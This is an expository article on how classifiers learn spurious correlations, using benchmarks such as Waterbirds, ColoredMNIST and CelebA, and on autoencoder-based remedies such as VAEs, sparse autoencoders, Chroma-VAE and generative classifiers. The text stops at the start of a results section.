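# Autoencoder-based methods for mitigating spurious correlations in classifiers

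## Spurious correlations, worst-group accuracy and three kinds of autoencoder

A spurious correlation is a statistical link between an input feature and the label that holds in a classifier's training data but may not hold elsewhere. Classifiers often learn to rely on such correlations and then fail on inputs where they do not hold. Some remedies use autoencoders, neural networks that compress an input into a code and reconstruct it from that code. Researchers have used them to separate the misleading feature from the useful ones, to generate images without it, and to find and remove it inside a trained model.

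Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, cite pneumonia classifiers that relied on metal tokens visible in the chest X-rays of particular hospitals. The token predicts the label when hospitals differ in how often they diagnose pneumonia, but it stops doing so when the classifier is used at a new hospital. The state of the lungs is the core feature, which defines the class. The token is a spurious feature, and it becomes a shortcut once a classifier has learned to rely on it.

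### Waterbirds

The standard test case comes from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted each one onto a new background, either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The classifier has to say whether the bird is a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. In the training set 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, give the resulting counts:

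| Bird | Background | Training images | Rule that reads only the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | Land | 3,498 | always right |
| Landbird | Water | 184 | always wrong |
| Waterbird | Land | 56 | always wrong |
| Waterbird | Water | 1,057 | always right |

A rule that ignores the bird and labels every image with a water background "waterbird" and every image with a land background "landbird" is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95.0%. Its accuracy on the 240 images in the two middle rows is 0%.

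Each row of the table is a group, made up of all the examples that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute. The spurious attribute records which value of the spurious feature an example has, which here is a water or land background. The minority groups are landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, where the usual link between background and label is broken. Group labels are annotations used in training to identify each example's group.

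Average accuracy hides failures on small groups, so researchers in this field report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *HSFM*, write it as

$$\mathrm{WGA}(f)=\min_{g}\ \mathrm{Acc}_g(f),$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $g$ runs over the groups, and $\mathrm{Acc}_g(f)$ is the share of group $g$ that $f$ classifies correctly. The background rule has an average accuracy of 95.0% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Sagawa and colleagues spread each kind of bird evenly over the two backgrounds in the test set, because otherwise the minority groups would be too small to measure reliably. When they report an average, however, they weight each group by its share of the training set. Under that convention a classifier with 100% on the majority groups and 60% on both minority groups still averages 98%.

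### How training arrives at the background

The usual way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to minimise the average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big).$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label and $f_\theta(x_i)$ the network's prediction. The loss $\ell$, normally the cross-entropy, grows as the prediction puts less probability on the correct label. The formula doesn't depend on which pixels the network uses, so the network can learn any feature that lowers the loss, and the background is often easier to learn than the bird. Roder and Schweighofer point out that backgrounds tend to have simple features and often dominate the image. Neural networks also tend to rely on simple predictive features at the expense of complex ones, which is called simplicity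 bias. Once a network has learned to use the background, its loss on 4,555 images is already low, and only the other 240 still push its parameters strongly towards using the bird.

Sagawa and colleagues measured this with ResNet-50, a standard image network. After one pass through the training data, its worst-group accuracy was 7.1% on the training images and 6.7% on the test images, close to that of the pure background rule. After 300 passes, it classified every training image correctly, but its worst-group accuracy on the test images was only 60.0%, against an average of 97.3%. The network had fitted the 240 exceptions in its training data without learning a rule that worked reliably on new ones.

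Such a network can still classify birds well when the background is removed. Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with ERM, then tested it on the same kind of birds against plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. For a network trained without any minority images, it rose from 38.4% to 94%. They argue that the network learns features of both bird and background, but that its final layer, which adds up the features to classify the image, gives the background too much weight.

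These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so they may have learned some of their bird features from it. Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar pattern without pretraining, on images that stack an easy handwritten digit above a harder picture. When the digit matched the label in every training image, worst-group accuracy was 0%. A linear classifier fitted to the network's internal features on balanced data could still identify the harder picture with high accuracy when it showed another digit or an item of clothing. It did less well when the picture showed a car or a truck, so a sufficiently strong and simple shortcut can leave the core feature poorly represented.

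A low worst-group accuracy is not proof that a classifier learned the shortcut, because unfamiliar backgrounds can also hurt one that never did. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network only on birds against grey backgrounds, so it had no background to exploit. It scored 75.2% on the worst group of ordinary Waterbirds images, hardly better than the 73.8% of the network trained on the biased set. The ERM baseline also varies with the training recipe. Sagawa and colleagues report 60.0%, Kirichenko and colleagues 73.8%, and Roder and Schweighofer 74.9%. An improvement is therefore easiest to interpret against a baseline from the same experiment.

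Recent general-purpose models also have uneven accuracy on these images. Roder and Schweighofer tested Qwen3-VL-Thinking, which takes images and text, by telling it to ignore the background, without training it on the task. It reached 86.5% overall and 70.6% on the worst group. CLIP, an older model that matches images with text, reached 60.0% and 31.5%. Neither model was trained on the Waterbirds labels, so part of the gap may come from disagreement over which species count as waterbirds.

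### Three other datasets

ColoredMNIST takes the handwritten digits of the MNIST collection and adds colour as the spurious feature. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, constructed it in three steps:

1. Give digits 0–4 the preliminary label 0 and digits 5–9 the preliminary label 1.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25 to obtain the final label.
3. Colour the digit red or green so that the colour usually agrees with the final label in training and usually disagrees with it in the test.

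The original version has two training sets, in which colour agrees with the label 80% and 90% of the time, and a test set in which it agrees 10% of the time. *Chroma-VAE* (Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) uses a single training set with 90% agreement.

Because of the random flips, a classifier that uses only the digit's shape can reach at most 75% accuracy in both training and test. One that uses only colour reaches 90% in training and 10% in the test. The most accurate rule on the training data always follows colour, because when shape and colour indicate different labels, colour is right three times as often (0.25 × 0.90 = 0.225 against 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.075). A classifier therefore has to give up training accuracy to do well on the ColoredMNIST test set, whereas on Waterbirds a classifier that recognised every bird would have higher training accuracy than one that used only the background.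 Arjovsky and colleagues found that ERM scored 87.4% on their training sets and 17.1% on the test set, while a network given greyscale digits scored 73.0% on the test set.

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs with labelled attributes. The usual task is to predict whether the person has blond hair, and the spurious attribute is gender, which the dataset records as male or female. The correlation occurs naturally because blond men are rare in the collection, making up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images (0.9%). In the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, ERM had an average accuracy of 94.8% but a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. Researchers can paste more waterbirds onto forests, but they can't produce more photographs of blond men at will, so the group that matters most is also small in the evaluation data.

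Experiments on text often use *Bias in Bios* (2019), a collection of short biographies. The classifier predicts a person's occupation, and gender is again the spurious attribute. If most nurses in the training set are women and most professors are men, the classifier can predict occupation from pronouns and first names without using any information about the person's work. The gender cue is spread over many words, so deleting one token does not remove it.

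### Remedies that do not use an autoencoder

Autoencoder methods are alternatives to several simpler procedures, which differ mainly in the labels they require. All of these procedures need class labels, and ERM needs only those. Group labels take more work to collect. For example, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) point out in *Just Train Twice* that for a toxic-comment classifier, annotators would have to mark every demographic identity each comment mentions.

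Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), the method of Sagawa and colleagues, minimises the average loss on the group where it is highest, rather than over all examples. It needs a group label for every training example.

Just Train Twice (JTT) trains an ERM model briefly, collects the training examples that this model gets wrong, and trains a second model with those examples given several times the weight. It uses no group labels in training, but Liu and colleagues use a small validation set with group labels to choose settings such as the length of the first stage.

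*Learning from Failure* (LfF; Nam et al., 2020) trains two networks side by side. A special loss pushes the first towards whatever is easy to learn, and the second gives extra weight to examples that are hard for the first. LfF also trains without group labels, but the results that *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) lists for LfF and JTT use group labels in validation. Without those labels, both methods fall below ERM on CelebA.

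Last-layer retraining, which Kirichenko and colleagues call deep feature reweighting (DFR), keeps the features of an ERM network fixed and fits a new final linear layer on a small dataset with the same number of examples from each group. It needs group labels only for that dataset.

### Three kinds of autoencoder

A plain autoencoder consists of an encoder $E$, which turns an input $x$ into a code $z=E(x)$, and a decoder $D$, which turns the code back into an approximation of the input, $\hat{x}=D(z)$. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error

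$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AE}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\lVert x_i-D(E(x_i))\big\rVert^2,$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and the double bars with the square mean "take the difference at every pixel, square it, and add up the results". The vector space of all codes is the latent space. A code usually holds far fewer numbers than the image, so the encoder cannot copy its input and has to exploit regularities in the data. The loss counts every pixel alike. On a Waterbirds image, an error over the whole lake costs much more than an error in the shape of the beak, which is one reason to doubt that reconstruction alone protects a classifier from shortcuts.

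A variational autoencoder (VAE) encodes each input as a probability distribution over codes. For an image $x$ the encoder outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a variance $\sigma_j^2$ for every dimension $j$ of the latent space. Together they define a Gaussian distribution $q_\phi(z\mid x)$, where $\phi$ stands for the encoder's parameters. During training the procedure draws a code $z$ at random from this distribution, passes it to the decoder, and minimises

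$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{VAE}}(x)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q_\phi(z\mid x)}\big[\log p_\theta(x\mid z)\big]+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\phi(z\mid x)\,\big\Vert\,p(z)\big).$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction term. Here $p_\theta(x\mid z)$ is the probability density that the decoder, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to the original image given the code $z$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random draws of $z$. If the decoder's output is a Gaussian with a fixed variance, this term equals the plain autoencoder's squared error up to a scale factor and a constant.

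The other term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which measures how far the distribution of codes for this image lies from a fixed prior $p(z)$. The prior is normally a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension, and the divergence then has a simple form:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j\big(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-1-\log\sigma_j^2\big).$$

A dimension with mean 0 and variance 1 for every image adds nothing to this sum, but it carries no information about the image. A dimension can carry information only if its distribution changes with the image, and any such change adds to the loss. The KL term therefore penalizes stored information, and the weight $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty is.

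With $\beta=1$, the loss is the negative of the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which never exceeds the log-probability of the image under the model. Yang and colleagues use this standard form. Values above 1 define the β-VAE, which is meant to make the latent dimensions independent of one another. The aim is disentanglement, where different dimensions carry different factors of the data, such as colour in one and digit shape in others. The prior also makes the decoder useful as a generator. One can replace part of a code with random values from the prior, decode the result, and see what changed in the image.

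A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes as its input the internal activations of a model that has already been trained. Let $h$ be the vector of $d$ activations that one layer of a classifier produces for some image or text. The SAE computes

$$u=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h+b_{\mathrm{enc}}),\qquad \hat{h}=W_{\mathrm{dec}}u+b_{\mathrm{dec}},$$

and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SAE}}(h)=\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{m}|u_j|.$$

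$W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ and $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ are matrices of learned weights, $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ and $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector $u$ contains $m$ hidden units, called SAE latents, where $m$ is usually larger than $d$. The sum of absolute values is the L1 penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The penalty drives most latents to exactly zero on any given input, so the few active latents must reconstruct the whole activation vector. Designers normally fix the length of the columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the latents and enlarging the columns to compensate.

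The L1 penalty also shrinks the values of the latents that stay active. A common alternative is to drop the penalty, keep only the $k$ largest latent values, set the others to zero, and train the SAE on the squared error alone.

Each latent contributes its value times one column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ to the reconstruction. Ablating a latent by setting it to zero or to its mean therefore removes its contribution along that direction or holds it constant, and leaves the contributions of the other latents unchanged. For a Waterbirds classifier, ideally one latent would be active on water and another on webbed feet. But the loss rewards only accurate reconstruction and sparsity, so researchers have to check afterwards whether a latent represents a single concept.

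### Where an autoencoder can act

An autoencoder can change the representation that a classifier receives. For example, training a VAE can move the spurious feature into one part of the code, and a new classifier can then learn from the rest. Another approach keeps the whole code but penalises the classifier when its output changes as the code moves in the direction of the spurious feature. The decoder can also generate training images for an ordinary classifier, such as waterbirds on land or versions of existing images without the spurious cue. With a sparse autoencoder, researchers can ablate the latents that respond to the spurious feature, which changes a trained model's activations but not its weights.

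None of the three losses above includes the class label or the spurious attribute, so training an autoencoder alone does not show which part of its code is spurious. Each method has to get that information from group labels, from a person who inspects the latents or reconstructions, or from an assumption about shortcuts, such as that they take little information to encode.

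## Why learning to reconstruct does not by itself remove a shortcut

An autoencoder must encode the bird to reconstruct a Waterbirds image well, whereas an ordinary classifier can reach a low loss on most of the training set using only the background. Many researchers therefore hoped, as Yang and colleagues note, that a model with a generative component would learn a fuller representation of the data, and that a classifier built on it would rely less on the shortcut. *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (2025) similarly argues that pixels provide "the most comprehensive and unbiased supervision", because learning from them takes little human intervention. But photographs of waterbirds usually show water, and reducing human intervention in training does not remove that correlation.

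A good code for a bird photo contains both the bird and the background. A classifier trained on that code learns from the same biased labels as one trained on the pixels, so it can still rely on the background. Even if a ColoredMNIST code had one number for colour and another for the digit's shape, the most accurate rule on the training data would still follow colour.

On Waterbirds, the bird predicts the label better than the background does, so a code that made the bird easy to recognise could help. The reconstruction loss doesn't guarantee such a code, and having the core feature somewhere in the representation is not enough. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) estimates how much information about class and colour is in the representations of networks trained with ERM on coloured digits. Worst-group accuracy dropped substantially when the representation carried more information about colour than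 about class, even if it carried a lot about class.

### Tests with reversed colours and blue patches

Yang and colleagues used ColoredMNIST to test whether learning to reconstruct images removes a shortcut, comparing two kinds of VAE classifier. In one, they trained the VAE and a classifier together, minimising the VAE loss plus a weighted cross-entropy loss. The classifier took the mean of each image's code as input, so the labels also influenced the encoder. In the other, they trained a VAE without labels and then fitted a classifier to its codes. They evaluated both on images where colour agreed with the label 90% of the time, as in training, and on images where it agreed only 10% of the time.

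| Classifier | Accuracy, colour agrees 90% | Accuracy, colour agrees 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that reads only colour | 90.0 | 10.0 |
| Ordinary classifier | 87.8 | 17.8 |
| VAE and classifier trained together | 89.0 | 13.2 |
| Classifier on a separately trained VAE | 89.7 | 11.4 |
| Ordinary classifier, black-and-white images | 60.8 | 65.6 |

The separately trained VAE gives the clearest result. Its encoder never saw a label, so it could not have learned to favour colour for its predictive value, yet the classifier fitted to its codes behaved almost exactly like the colour rule. The differences between 17.8%, 13.2% and 11.4% may be too small to support a reliable ranking, but neither VAE brought any improvement.

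Yang and colleagues used a different shortcut to study what a classifier with limited capacity retains. They pasted a 10 × 10 blue patch onto CelebA photographs of blond people with probability 0.9 and trained a classifier to predict blond hair. They then froze the classifier and trained a decoder to reconstruct the photographs from the classifier's hidden layer. The decoder reproduced the patch sharply but the faces poorly, and it tended to reconstruct photographs with the patch as the same generic face.

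They also varied the size of the hidden layer, using 4, 32 and 128 units, and used Grad-CAM to make heatmaps of the image regions that contribute most to a prediction. The smaller the layer, the more the classifier concentrated on the patch. With more units, it also used other parts of the photograph. A single bit can record whether the patch is present, while hair colour has to be recognised across different lighting and styles. Compression can therefore make a classifier more likely to rely on a shortcut when the labels also shape the code. The published heatmaps show only one test photograph, and few natural shortcuts are as compact as a blue square, so the experiment illustrates this tendency but doesn't measure how common it is.

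Chroma-VAE later used this tendency to try to confine the shortcut to one part of the code. But Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025) found in *Shortcut Invariance* that the rest of the code still held a scaled-down version of the shortcut, which logistic regression or a small neural network could recover.

In an appendix, Yang and colleagues tested the VAE classifiers on the patched faces and added a class-conditional model. This model learns what images of each class look like and assigns a new image to the class under which it is more probable.

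| Classifier | Patch on every blond person | No patches | Patch on every non-blond person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 99.83 | 90.90 | 4.45 |
| VAE and classifier trained together | 99.65 | 89.47 | 4.69 |
| Classifier on a separately trained VAE | 99.64 | 91.49 | 9.86 |
| Class-conditional model | 93.52 | 61.19 | 3.95 |

All four classifiers failed when the patch moved to the other class. The class-conditional model also did much worse than the others on photographs without patches, which suggests that it was a weak face classifier to begin with.

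### Why disentanglement gives no guarantee

If an autoencoder put colour in one dimension and shape in another, one could delete the colour dimension and train a classifier on the rest. But training on images alone does not guarantee such a code. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved this for latent variables $z$ with $d>1$ dimensions and a prior that factorises, $p(z)=\prod_i p(z_i)$, which means that the dimensions are independent. For any such prior there are infinitely many one-to-one maps $f$ that leave the distribution of $z$ unchanged but mix all its dimensions, so that

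$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j}\neq 0\quad\text{almost everywhere, for all } i \text{ and } j.$$

A rotation gives a simple example. Let $z_1$ stand for colour and $z_2$ for shape, both independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, and define

$$\hat z_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad \hat z_2=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

The new variables are also independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. A decoder that first undoes the rotation produces the same images with the same probabilities. No amount of image data can distinguish the two models, but deleting $\hat z_1$ removes part of the colour and part of the shape.

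The theorem assumes the method sees only images and that nothing restricts the model or the data. Locatello and colleagues stress that disentanglement may still work in practice if the model's built-in preferences suit the data. To test this, they trained more than 12,000 models, covering six VAE-based methods and seven datasets, with 50 random starts for each setting. The random start and the strength of the regularisation affected disentanglement more than the choice of method did. They also found no way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels for the true factors.

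A spurious correlation makes the problem worse, because colour and shape are then no longer independent in the data. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the true factors are correlated, that the model's prior factorises, and that a smooth one-to-one map with a smooth inverse turns the true factors into the model's latent variables. Under these assumptions, a model that matches the data distribution perfectly must be entangled.

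In a disentangled code, each latent variable depends on only one true factor. If the latent variables are independent, the factors must be independent too, which contradicts the assumption that they are correlated. On Waterbirds, a disentangled model with an independent prior would sample the bird and the background separately, so it would generate too many waterbirds on land and fit the training images less well than an entangled model. An entangled code can therefore fit better than a disentangled one when the factors are correlated, whereas in the setting of Locatello and colleagues the two fit equally well. The proof does not cover a factor with only two values, such as land or water, because no smooth one-to-one map turns it into a continuous latent variable.

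Träuble and colleagues also trained 4,260 models on artificial images in which they could set the strength of the correlation. In one dataset they correlated the size of an object with the viewing angle and computed an entanglement score, which is higher when two factors are harder to separate in the code. Averaged over 180 models, the score was 0.38 at the strongest correlation and 0.08 with no correlation. The median score for uncorrelated pairs of factors stayed between 0.08 and 0.09. The effect was smaller in two other datasets, with scores of 0.17 against 0.13 in one and 0.20 against 0.16 in the other. In models trained on strongly correlated data, they typically found one latent dimension that followed the correlation, changing size and angle together, and another that captured deviations from it.

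These models still retained the information. One of them could reconstruct combinations of size and angle that never occurred in training, although it still mixed the two factors in its code. Linearly correcting the two entangled dimensions, using 100 images labelled for both factors, reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.17. This correction can fail for factors without a natural order, such as colour categories. Training on pairs of images that differed in only one factor often gave perfect disentanglement. Both methods add information that reconstruction does not provide.

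### Classifiers that compare class likelihoods

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, report much better results for models that generate the input given the class. A classifier on an autoencoder's code learns $p(y\mid z)$, the probability of label $y$ given the code $z$, and can ignore any part of the code it doesn't need. A generative classifier learns $p(x\mid y)$, the probability of the whole input $x$ given the label, and predicts

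$$\hat y=\arg\max_y\; p(x\mid y)\,p(y).$$

For images, Li and colleagues use a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise. They add noise to the test image, use the network to predict that noise under each possible label, and choose the label with the smallest average error. For Waterbirds, they repeat this with 100 noise samples for each of the two labels, so one prediction takes 200 passes through the network. For text, they put a class marker before the first word and choose the class for which a language model assigns the whole text the highest probability.

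This can help on Waterbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds but only 5% of landbirds appear on water, so a water background is 19 times as likely for a waterbird as for a landbird. If the bird's appearance is independent of the background within each class, the model multiplies the likelihood ratios for the two. With equal class probabilities, it classifies a landbird on water correctly if the bird's appearance is more than 19 times as likely for a landbird as for a waterbird, which is enough to outweigh the evidence from the background.

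Li and colleagues compared generative classifiers with ERM, LfF, JTT and class balancing. No method used group labels, even to choose settings. Besides Waterbirds and CelebA, they used tissue images from a new hospital (Camelyon17), satellite images from a later period (FMoW) and online comments that may be toxic (CivilComments). The table gives worst-group accuracy, except for Camelyon17, where it gives accuracy at the new hospital.

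| Dataset | ERM | Best non-generative method | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon17 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

The generative classifier came first on all five datasets, but the margins vary widely. On CelebA it beat simple class balancing by only half a point. On CivilComments its ordinary test accuracy was 79.8%, compared with 90.6% for ERM.

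Li and colleagues trained all the classifiers behind the Waterbirds gap from scratch. ERM baselines reported by other groups, which started from ImageNet weights, reached between 60.0% and 74.9% on the worst group. However, the diffusion model worked on codes from a pretrained VAE. When Li and colleagues replaced that VAE with a simple linear compression of image patches, worst-group accuracy fell from 79.4% to 61.7%, which is still almost twice the accuracy of ERM from scratch. On Camelyon17, the linear compression did better than the VAE, at 93.8% against 90.8%.

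Learning to model the input was not enough to produce these gains. On CivilComments, Li and colleagues' language model reached a worst-group accuracy of 61.4% with the class marker at the start of the text. They then moved the marker to the end, so that the model learned to predict the text without knowing the class and then predicted the class. Worst-group accuracy was then 35.4%, almost the same as the 35.7% for the same architecture trained only to predict the class. The language model is not an autoencoder, but the comparison separates the benefit of modelling the input from the benefit of modelling it given the class.

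Li and colleagues attribute the advantage partly to the training signal. An ordinary classifier learns little more from the majority examples once the shortcut fits them. The generative model's gradients did not shrink in the same way, because the model can always improve its prediction of the rest of the text.

They also studied an artificial dataset with labels $y=\pm1$. The core feature has mean $y$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the spurious feature equals $yB$ with probability 0.9 and $-yB$ otherwise. The remaining features are noise. The generative method is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which fits a Gaussian to each class with a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and gives the features the weights

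$$w=\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{+1}-\mu_{-1}),$$

where $\mu_{+1}$ and $\mu_{-1}$ are the class means. With unlimited data and $\sigma=0.15$, the core weight is $2/0.15^2\approx 89$. The spurious feature has variance $0.36B^2$ within each class, so its weight is $1.6B/(0.36B^2)$ and it adds or subtracts about 4.4, whatever the size of $B$. The core feature easily wins. In their experiments, LDA put almost no weight on the spurious feature after as few as 16 examples, while logistic regression, the non-generative method, needed thousands.

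With $\sigma=0.6$, the core weight falls to about 5.6. When the features disagree, the classifier then predicts the correct label only if the core feature exceeds 0.8 in that label's direction, which happens about 63% of the time. In the corresponding experiment, LDA did worse than logistic regression on average and on the minority groups. A generative classifier such as LDA gives more weight to features that predict the label consistently, so its robustness depends on the core feature being one of them.

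This helps explain why Yang and colleagues' class-conditional model could fail while Li and colleagues' models succeeded. By Bayes' rule, an exact generative classifier and an exact ordinary classifier compute the same label probabilities, so both would follow colour on ColoredMNIST. In the patch experiment, as Yang and colleagues describe it, only blond people have the patch in training. An exact model of the training data would therefore assign zero probability to a non-blond person with a patch, even one with very dark hair. On Waterbirds, both classes appear on both backgrounds, so evidence from the bird can outweigh evidence from the background.

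The models also differed in quality. Yang and colleagues used networks with four convolutional layers for the patched faces, and their class-conditional model reached only 61.19% without patches. Li and colleagues used a diffusion model with 395 million parameters. They did not run it on the patched faces, so it is unclear how much of the difference in results comes from the data and how much from the model. They also say that each prediction currently takes an impractical amount of computation.

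### Masked autoencoders

A masked autoencoder (MAE) hides part of an image and learns to reconstruct the missing patches from the visible ones. Because it cannot copy the missing patches, it might have to learn about whole objects. Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling*, proved that masking can help in a simplified linear model where parts of the input share a hidden feature but have different amounts of noise. Masked reconstruction could recover the shared feature from a number of examples proportional to the input size, in cases where ordinary reconstruction failed. This could help or hurt with shortcuts, because a background such as a lake also spans many patches, and the model can easily predict the hidden water from the visible water.

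The work of 2025 and 2026 appears to lack a direct test, which would pretrain the same network on the same images with and without masked reconstruction, then compare worst-group accuracy after identical training on the labels. An older experiment comes close. In *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes* (2023), Kulkarni, Dery and colleagues added masked reconstruction as an extra task while training pretrained models on the labels. Without group labels, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 80.1% both with and without the extra task. With group labels for choosing settings, it was 85.3% with the task and 85.4% without. On a smaller version of CivilComments, predicting masked words raised worst-group accuracy from 51.6% to 58.3%, but the results varied by five to seven points between runs.

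Kulkarni and colleagues also worked out when reconstruction should favour the core feature. They considered a linear model that reconstructs each feature separately from a noisy copy. If feature $i$ has variance $\sigma_i^2$ within each class and class means of $\pm1$, its best weight is

$$w_i=\frac{\sigma_i^2+1}{\sigma_i^2+1+\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}.$$

In Kulkarni and colleagues' example, the core feature has variance 0.6, the spurious feature 0.1 and the noise 1, which gives weights of 0.62 and 0.52. Reconstruction favours the core feature here because that feature varies more. In bird images where the background varied more than the bird, the same formula would favour the background. Even when the core feature varies more, the model's capacity must be restricted, because a model with enough capacity can reconstruct both features and still classify by the shortcut. Kulkarni and colleagues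 therefore penalised the activations of the layer shared by reconstruction and classification. With this penalty and no group labels, worst-group accuracy rose by up to about four points over ERM.

Lower reconstruction error does not reliably mean better classification either. *From Linearity to Non-Linearity* (2025) reports that the reconstruction error of masked autoencoders kept falling during pretraining but did not predict their later classification accuracy, whether a linear classifier was trained on fixed features or the whole network was trained further. The paper measured ordinary accuracy and did not test for reliance on shortcuts.

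Recent results for other pretrained models suggest that an improvement on Waterbirds would be hard to credit to masking. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) reports that the image models DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer did not seem to pick up the background shortcut at all, for reasons that remain unclear. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) found, across many architectures and pretraining methods, that models with higher average accuracy tended to have higher worst-group accuracy. A masked autoencoder that did well on Waterbirds might therefore just have better features overall, so isolating the effect of masking would require comparing it with other models of similar average accuracy.

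## Isolating the shortcut in part of the latent space and discarding it

A VAE trained on biased images stores the shortcut somewhere in its code, but its loss doesn't determine where. In Chroma-VAE, Yang and colleagues use the class labels to train a classifier on a small part of the code so that the shortcut collects there. They then discard that part and classify from the rest. The method needs no group labels. It relies on the tendency they saw with the blue patches, where a classifier with little capacity kept the most compact feature that predicted the label.

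### How Chroma-VAE splits the code

The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the code into two parts, $z=(z_1,z_2)$.
2. Train the encoder, the decoder and a classifier $g_1$ together. The decoder receives both parts of the code, but $g_1$ receives only $z_1$.
3. Freeze the encoder and discard $g_1$.
4. Train a new classifier $g_2$ on $z_2$ alone, with the same images and labels as before.

The loss in step 2 is the ordinary VAE loss plus a cross-entropy term $\ell$ with weight $\lambda$:

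$$\mathcal{L}(x,y)=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{VAE}}(x)+\lambda\,\ell\big(g_1(z_1),\,y\big).$$

The reconstruction error affects the whole code, while the label error reaches the encoder only through $z_1$. On ColoredMNIST, $g_1$ can predict 90% of the labels from colour, and storing red or green takes a single bit, much less than storing the shape of a digit. If $z_1$ is small, colour is therefore the easiest way to lower the label error, and the shape information the decoder needs has to go into $z_2$.

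The KL term discourages storing the colour twice, but only indirectly. It is a sum over dimensions, so a bit of information adds the same amount to the term in either part of the code. Once the decoder can read the colour from $z_1$, storing it again in $z_2$ increases the KL term and barely improves the reconstruction. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey that calls this family of methods latent-space splitting, says that Chroma-VAE uses a mutual-information criterion to force the two parts to encode different things, but Chroma-VAE's loss contains no such term. Other methods do add one. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) penalises statistical dependence between the two parts, but it also trains one of them on labels for the spurious attribute.

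Chroma-VAE has two main hyperparameters, the total number of dimensions in $z$ and the share of them given to $z_1$. If $z_1$ is too large, it can also hold the core feature, and discarding $z_1$ then leaves $g_2$ with little to learn from. If $z_1$ is too small to hold the shortcut, part of the shortcut goes into $z_2$. Yang and colleagues chose different settings for different datasets.

Ordinary validation accuracy is a poor way to choose these settings. On ColoredMNIST images with the usual colours, Pal and colleagues report 89.7% accuracy for ERM and 72.5% for Chroma-VAE. Choosing the setting with the highest accuracy on such images would leave the colour in $z_2$.

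### Checking the split with the decoder

To inspect the split without group labels, one replaces either part of an image's code with random values from the prior and decodes the result:

$$\hat{x}_{(1)}=D(z_1,\varepsilon_2),\qquad \hat{x}_{(2)}=D(\varepsilon_1,z_2),\qquad \varepsilon_1,\varepsilon_2\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I).$$

Yang and colleagues call these partial reconstructions. If the split has worked on ColoredMNIST, repeated draws of $\hat{x}_{(1)}$ keep the original colour and vary the digit, while draws of $\hat{x}_{(2)}$ keep the digit and vary the colour. A person still has to judge from the images which feature is spurious. If $\hat{x}_{(1)}$ kept the digit's shape, $z_1$ would hold the core feature, and discarding $z_1$ would harm the classifier.

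The check can miss a weak trace of the shortcut. The decoder may take the colour from $z_1$ and ignore a faint copy in $z_2$, so $\hat{x}_{(2)}$ changes colour freely. A classifier trained on $z_2$ is likely to use that copy because it has no access to $z_1$.

### Results

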